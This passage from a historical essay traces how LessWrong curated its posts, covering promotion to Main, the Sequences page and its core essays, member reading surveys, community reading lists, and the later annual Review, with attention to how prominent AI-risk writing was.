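There is no reliable evidence of whether editors promoted the highest-scoring AI posts, including Karnofsky's critique and Yudkowsky's reply to it. LessWrong Wiki's *2012 Articles* lists each post's title, author and the concepts it introduced, but not whether it was promoted. GreaterWrong's listings show dates, scores and numbers of comments, but not the old green disks. A high score makes promotion more likely, but Michaelsullivan's grey circles show that high-scoring posts were not always promoted. It is therefore impossible to test properly whether editors treated critical posts about AI differently from friendly ones.

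The remaining evidence is a few impressions of the front page and Main. On the About page, Yudkowsky recommended 15 sample posts to newcomers, on subjects such as politics, evidence and probability. None was mainly about AI. In Hallquist's thread, a reader described Main as a mixture of meetup announcements and in-depth decision theory that newcomers would find boring and opaque. After Main had closed to ordinary posts, another reader thought the home page looked like a corporate blog, with mostly news of MIRI, the Center for Applied Rationality, FHI and the community, and "a side dish of AI safety". By then the front page seems to have covered AI more through news of the organisations working on it than through arguments about it.

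### The closing of Main and what replaced it

Vaniver closed Main to new posts on 19 February 2016, according to LessWrong's dated list of posts. The moderators' notice *Articles in Main*, from later that year, also places the closing in February, and a member explained in *Open Thread April 4* (2016) that Main was already disabled. The date of "mid-2016" on a later LessWrong About page must therefore be wrong.

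Posting to Main was disabled because too few people were reading that section. In *Posting to Main currently disabled*, Vaniver explained that authors often had to choose between the extra karma in Main and the larger audience in Discussion. One member fondly recalled when a demotion to Discussion had caused "much weeping and gnashing of teeth". Vaniver hoped to replace the two sections with tags that readers could weight for themselves. A reader might add 3 points to parenting posts and subtract 10 from meetup posts, so that only very popular meetup posts would still appear.

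For a while after Main closed, the moderators still promoted posts that they wanted in the RSS feed, and Vaniver offered to move finished drafts into Main for authors who had worked hard on them. By April the only recent posts in Main were meetup notices and the community survey. Since hardly anyone looked at Main any more, the moderators considered advertising each newly promoted post in Discussion, with either a separate link or a comment in the open thread.

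The new site opened for public testing in September 2017. Its developers planned for members to post on personal blogs within the site, from which moderators and trusted users would move the better posts to the front page. At first, however, anyone could post to the front page, and moderators moved a post back to its author's blog only if it broke the norms, according to the team's *1/9/2018 Update Frontpage Views* (2018). As the number of posts grew, the developers built tools for sorting them. *User Facing Changes* says that a moderator could leave a new post on the personal blog, move it to the front page or delete it. Moderators also began to mark a much smaller number of posts as "curated", the closest equivalent to the old promotion. LessWrong's *Site Meta* page lists the launch of a podcast of curated posts in June 2022.

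## The Sequences page and the reading lists

### Core, major and minor

The front page mostly showed recent posts, so readers who wanted the best older ones had to look on the wiki, where the main guide was the Sequences page. Roughly half of Yudkowsky's 700 or so essays belonged to a named series on one theme. Four of these series had the label "core sequences", according to LessWrong Wiki's *Original Sequences*, which preserves the old lists. "Map and Territory" explains what truth and evidence are. "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions" is about explanations that sound good but explain nothing. "How to Actually Change Your Mind" covers the habits that keep people attached to false beliefs, and "Reductionism" argues that complicated things consist entirely of simpler ones.

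The wiki also divided the sequences into major and minor, but only by size. Within a sequence, bold type marked the more important essays and italics the less important ones. An indented essay was a tangent to the one above it. An older version of the page also used small type for unimportant essays, and editors sometimes left those out. Some sequences had prerequisites. The wiki's *Reductionism Sequence* listed posts from two other sequences that people had to read first.

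| Sequence | Entries | Core | Essays about AI, or close to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map and Territory | 9 | Yes | – |
| Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions | 29 | Yes | – |
| How to Actually Change Your Mind | 100 | Yes | – |
| Reductionism | 39 | Yes | – |
| The Simple Math of Evolution | 9 | No | – |
| A Human's Guide to Words | 28 | No | – |
| Quantum Physics | 55 | No | That Alien Message |
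| Metaethics | 38 | No | Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps |
| Fun Theory | 26 | No | Nonperson Predicates; Failed Utopia #4-2 |
| Ethical Injunctions | 8 | No | – |
| Yudkowsky's Coming of Age | 14 | No | Above-Average AI Scientists; The Magnitude of His Own Folly |
| Challenging the Difficult | 15 | No | Shut Up and Do the Impossible |
| The Craft and the Community | 31 | No | – |

The core comes to 177 entries, or 167 different essays, because ten of them appear twice.

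None of the core sequences is about AI, though a core essay may use it as an example. "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence" objects to people who argue about AI from films. The essays that deal with AI directly are outside the core sequences. In "Yudkowsky's Coming of Age", Yudkowsky describes how he changed his mind about the dangers of building AI. "Metaethics" and "Fun Theory" ask what is worth wanting, which matters a great deal to anyone planning to give goals to a superintelligent machine. The wiki listed the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky separately, as another collection from the same period. "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", a 2007 essay on why a machine that grants wishes would need to share human values, is in none of the old lists.

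This arrangement suited Yudkowsky's plan to teach reasoning first, but a newcomer could finish the core without learning why he thought AI was dangerous. Most of the FAQ's required reading for anyone who thought they had an easy way to make AI safe was outside the core.

### How the page gained its authority

Volunteers maintained the wiki, but Yudkowsky had designed the Sequences page and defended its design. In December 2009 he reversed several edits that made people click more than once to reach an essay, because he thought each extra click would lose readers. In a discussion preserved on the LessWrong Wiki, he called the Sequences page "probably the most important page on the Wiki". In January 2011 Vladimir Nesov, another editor, removed links that a member had added under each heading, since the page already had a section for them.

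The introduction said that without reading "Mysterious Answers" and "Reductionism", "nothing else on Less Wrong will make much sense". The member whose links Nesov removed had also complained about this sentence. The page called "Map and Territory" introductory, which suggested starting there, but the sentence seemed to imply that that sequence wouldn't make much sense until the reader had finished the other two.

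The FAQ gave the page more weight by sending newcomers there first. Its answer about downvotes listed ignorance of the archives, "especially the sequences", as one likely reason for them. Even rival reading lists were generally presented as shortcuts into the Sequences or preparation for them, with links to the full version.

### How many members had read them?

Fewer people had read the Sequences than the FAQ might suggest. In the *2011 Survey Results*, 253 people, or 23.2 percent, said they had read almost all of the Sequences, and about 54 percent had read at least half. Another 89 people had never looked at them and 234 had given them only a quick glance, which together is about 30 percent. (The published figure of 32.5 percent for the 234 must be a slip, as it would make them a larger share than the 253.) Since only 253 respondents had read almost all of the Sequences, at least 49 of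 the 302 who had been around since the Overcoming Bias days had not.

The results were similar in late 2012, when about a quarter had read roughly all of the Sequences and 99 people said they had not known the Sequences existed until they took the survey. But nearly half of the 2012 respondents were lurkers, who read the site without posting, and people who wrote for LessWrong had probably read more of the Sequences than the average respondent. Neither survey's figures separate the core of the Sequences from the rest, so many who had read "about 25 percent" may have read most of the reading requested in the FAQ.

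On 18 April 2011, some members began reposting the old essays in Discussion, one a day in date order, starting with "The Martial Art of Rationality". The organisers explained that people often enjoyed a new blog post but found working through the old essays a chore. The plan in *Introduction to the Sequence Reruns* (2011) covered 702 of Yudkowsky's posts, including those outside the named sequences, and possibly Hanson's side of the AI debate. Each rerun had a link, a short summary from the wiki and a new comment thread. Anyone could put up the day's post from a template, which was supposed to take about five minutes.

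The reruns lasted well over a year and followed the calendar of the old blog, so they gave AI more prominence than the core did. By late November 2012 they had reached the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, but they do not seem to have revived it. LessWrong lists eight reruns between 26 November and 3 December, including "Total Tech Wars" and "Singletons Rule OK". They scored between 3 and 7 points, and four of them have no comments, while a new essay by Yudkowsky from the same week, "Causal Universes", has 395.

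### Other lists and how their makers chose

The user XiXiDu compiled a reading list to cover what a reader needed to know before LessWrong would make sense. The first version, *How to better understand and participate on LW*, annoyed people by telling them what to "read and memorize". One newcomer took it to mean that with years of hard work they might one day participate at a basic level. The revised version, *References & Resources for LessWrong* (2010), opens by telling readers not to flinch and explains that most of the references are optional. They are largely textbooks, lectures and encyclopedia articles, and the list labels free, easy and controversial items.

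XiXiDu soon decided that AI was too big and too important for the miscellaneous section and gave it its own category. The entries include "Creating Friendly AI", "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", "Three Major Singularity Schools" and the Singularity Institute's own reading lists. Most of this is background from outside LessWrong, so the list is better evidence of what people thought an informed member should know about AI than of which posts they admired. In the same month Nesov published a separate list for would-be researchers, "Recommended Reading for Friendly AI Research", which appears two entries before XiXiDu's list in LessWrong Wiki's *2010 Articles*.

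Academian's *An abridged introduction to LessWrong* offered a "personal choice and ordering" for people with a background in science. It names about 40 essays, mostly from the core, and for the 100 entries of "How to Actually Change Your Mind" it suggests only a look at the table of contents. It has no section on AI. Academian also valued the Top list, but noted in *Yes, a blog* that it worked like an "anti-sieve": nearly everything on it was clever, but any given reader would find a lot of great material missing.

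The reading order that jimrandomh suggested in 2011 came closer to combining votes with judgment, because a post's score was one of several considerations behind it.

Luke Muehlhauser looked for new ideas, regardless of popularity, when he compiled the index *Original Research on Less Wrong* (2012). It includes posts with significant original research and excludes those that merely summarise earlier work. He took suggestions from readers but admitted that he would make many subjective decisions. One commenter asked how he could judge originality, since LessWrong and academia often used different words for the same thing and a judge would have to be an expert in both. The index had 78 posts by 17 December 2012, and he kept adding to it until at least January 2014.

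AI takes up far more of this list than of the others. One of its four sections covers decision theory, AI architectures and mathematical logic, and another covers AI-risk strategy. The other two are on general philosophy and on ethics. The technical section includes Wei Dai's "Towards a New Decision Theory", Stuart Armstrong's "The mathematics of reduced impact" and a post by the user Benja on how an AI could replace itself with a better version that trusts as much mathematics as the original. The strategy section includes the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, Paul Christiano's "Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI", Armstrong's "Tools versus agents" and Yudkowsky's "Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'".

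Karnofsky's critique, which prompted those last two posts, has no entry, and neither does "The AI in a box boxes you". These are the two highest-scoring posts in the earlier table of AI posts, while "Tools versus agents" has the lowest score there, so votes and Muehlhauser's judgment produced very different selections. Muehlhauser may have left out the critique because he regarded it as an evaluation of a charity, but its argument about tools was original enough to need two replies that he did count as research. He also ran the institute that Karnofsky had criticised, which may have influenced his choice.

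### Was there an official "best of"?

The wiki does not seem to have had a list of the blog's best posts. LessWrong Wiki's *Categories* defines its category "Featured articles" as the best articles on the wiki itself. The closest thing to a list of best posts was LessWrong Wiki's *Rationality materials*, a page that the FAQ credits to the user Tetronian. It samples the sequences and then recommends standalone posts under 11 headings, the last of which is "Existential risk and risks from artificial intelligence". The page also counts "A Human's Guide to Words" as core, so it was not quite settled which sequences were core.

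In practice several lists together picked out the best posts, and the Sequences page covered more than its name implied. A reader replying to Academian thought "Truly Part of You" was the best single summary of the site and regretted that it was not in any sequence. Another answered that the page had long since become a place to collect all the fundamental early posts, and that someone should add it. The post is now in "Mysterious Answers". Good posts by people other than Yudkowsky were less likely to be added this way, and one member suspected that posts outside a sequence were soon orphaned and seldom read.

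### Too long, too hard and too much Yudkowsky

A reader who wanted to introduce friends to LessWrong found that sending them the list of sequences was "overwhelming, to say the least". The FAQ described the Sequences as relatively straightforward and written for amateurs, but it also told people who already considered themselves rational that the Sequences contained "some pretty advanced stuff".

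The complaint about authorship was more serious. One critic of Academian's post thought people learned rationality through debate, and that mainstream philosophy was better off without a leader and a set of canonical works. The wiki also listed sequences by other people, including Anna Salamon on decision theory, Alicorn on self-knowledge and Scott Alexander on priming, but none of these was core. Academian argued that the Sequences gave people a shared language, so that even those who disagreed with LessWrong could explain their disagreement better after reading them. That is a good reason to have common reading, but it doesn't explain why one person should have written nearly all of it.

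Members mostly responded by making the material easier to get through. Besides the abridged guides, they produced e-book versions and a graph of which essays depended on which, and a company called Castify sold recordings by a professional voice actor. In 2015 MIRI published *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, an edited collection of 333 essays in six books and 26 sections. The LessWrong Wiki had recommended reading the sequences as the most systematic way to approach the archives, but after the book came out, its editors told newcomers to start with the book instead.

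The book runs to some 1,750 pages, and every essay in it is still by Yudkowsky. It is less than half the length of the full archive but contains about twice as many essays as the old core. It shortens "Quantum Physics" and "Metaethics" considerably and adds essays that had never belonged to a sequence, including "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", now in a section called "Fragile Purposes". AI therefore became more central to the recommended reading, although the debate with Hanson remained separate.

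People continued to shorten the Sequences. Members of the *Rationality Reading Group* read one section every two weeks, with a summary of each essay. A reader named Michael reduced each section to two or three pages in *Rationality: Abridged*, finished in January 2018. *Read The Sequences*, a later post on the EA Forum, points busy readers to 50 selected essays.

### Choosing again a year later

The people who made these lists had hindsight but relied on their own judgment, while the Top list drew on votes from many users, who mostly voted when a post was new. The later site's annual Review combines hindsight with many judges, since many users assess each post at least a year after it appeared. By then, people know whether they still use an idea, and reviewers can point out errors that the first readers missed. The site's team also hoped that authors would be encouraged to write things that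 lasted if they knew their posts would be judged later.

The Review's first round covered posts from 2018. It opened in November 2019, and voting followed in January 2020. Each later round has covered the next year's posts, with a preliminary vote to decide which ones go on to the review stage. No round seems to have covered posts from before 2018, so neither the Sequences nor Karnofsky's critique has been through the Review.
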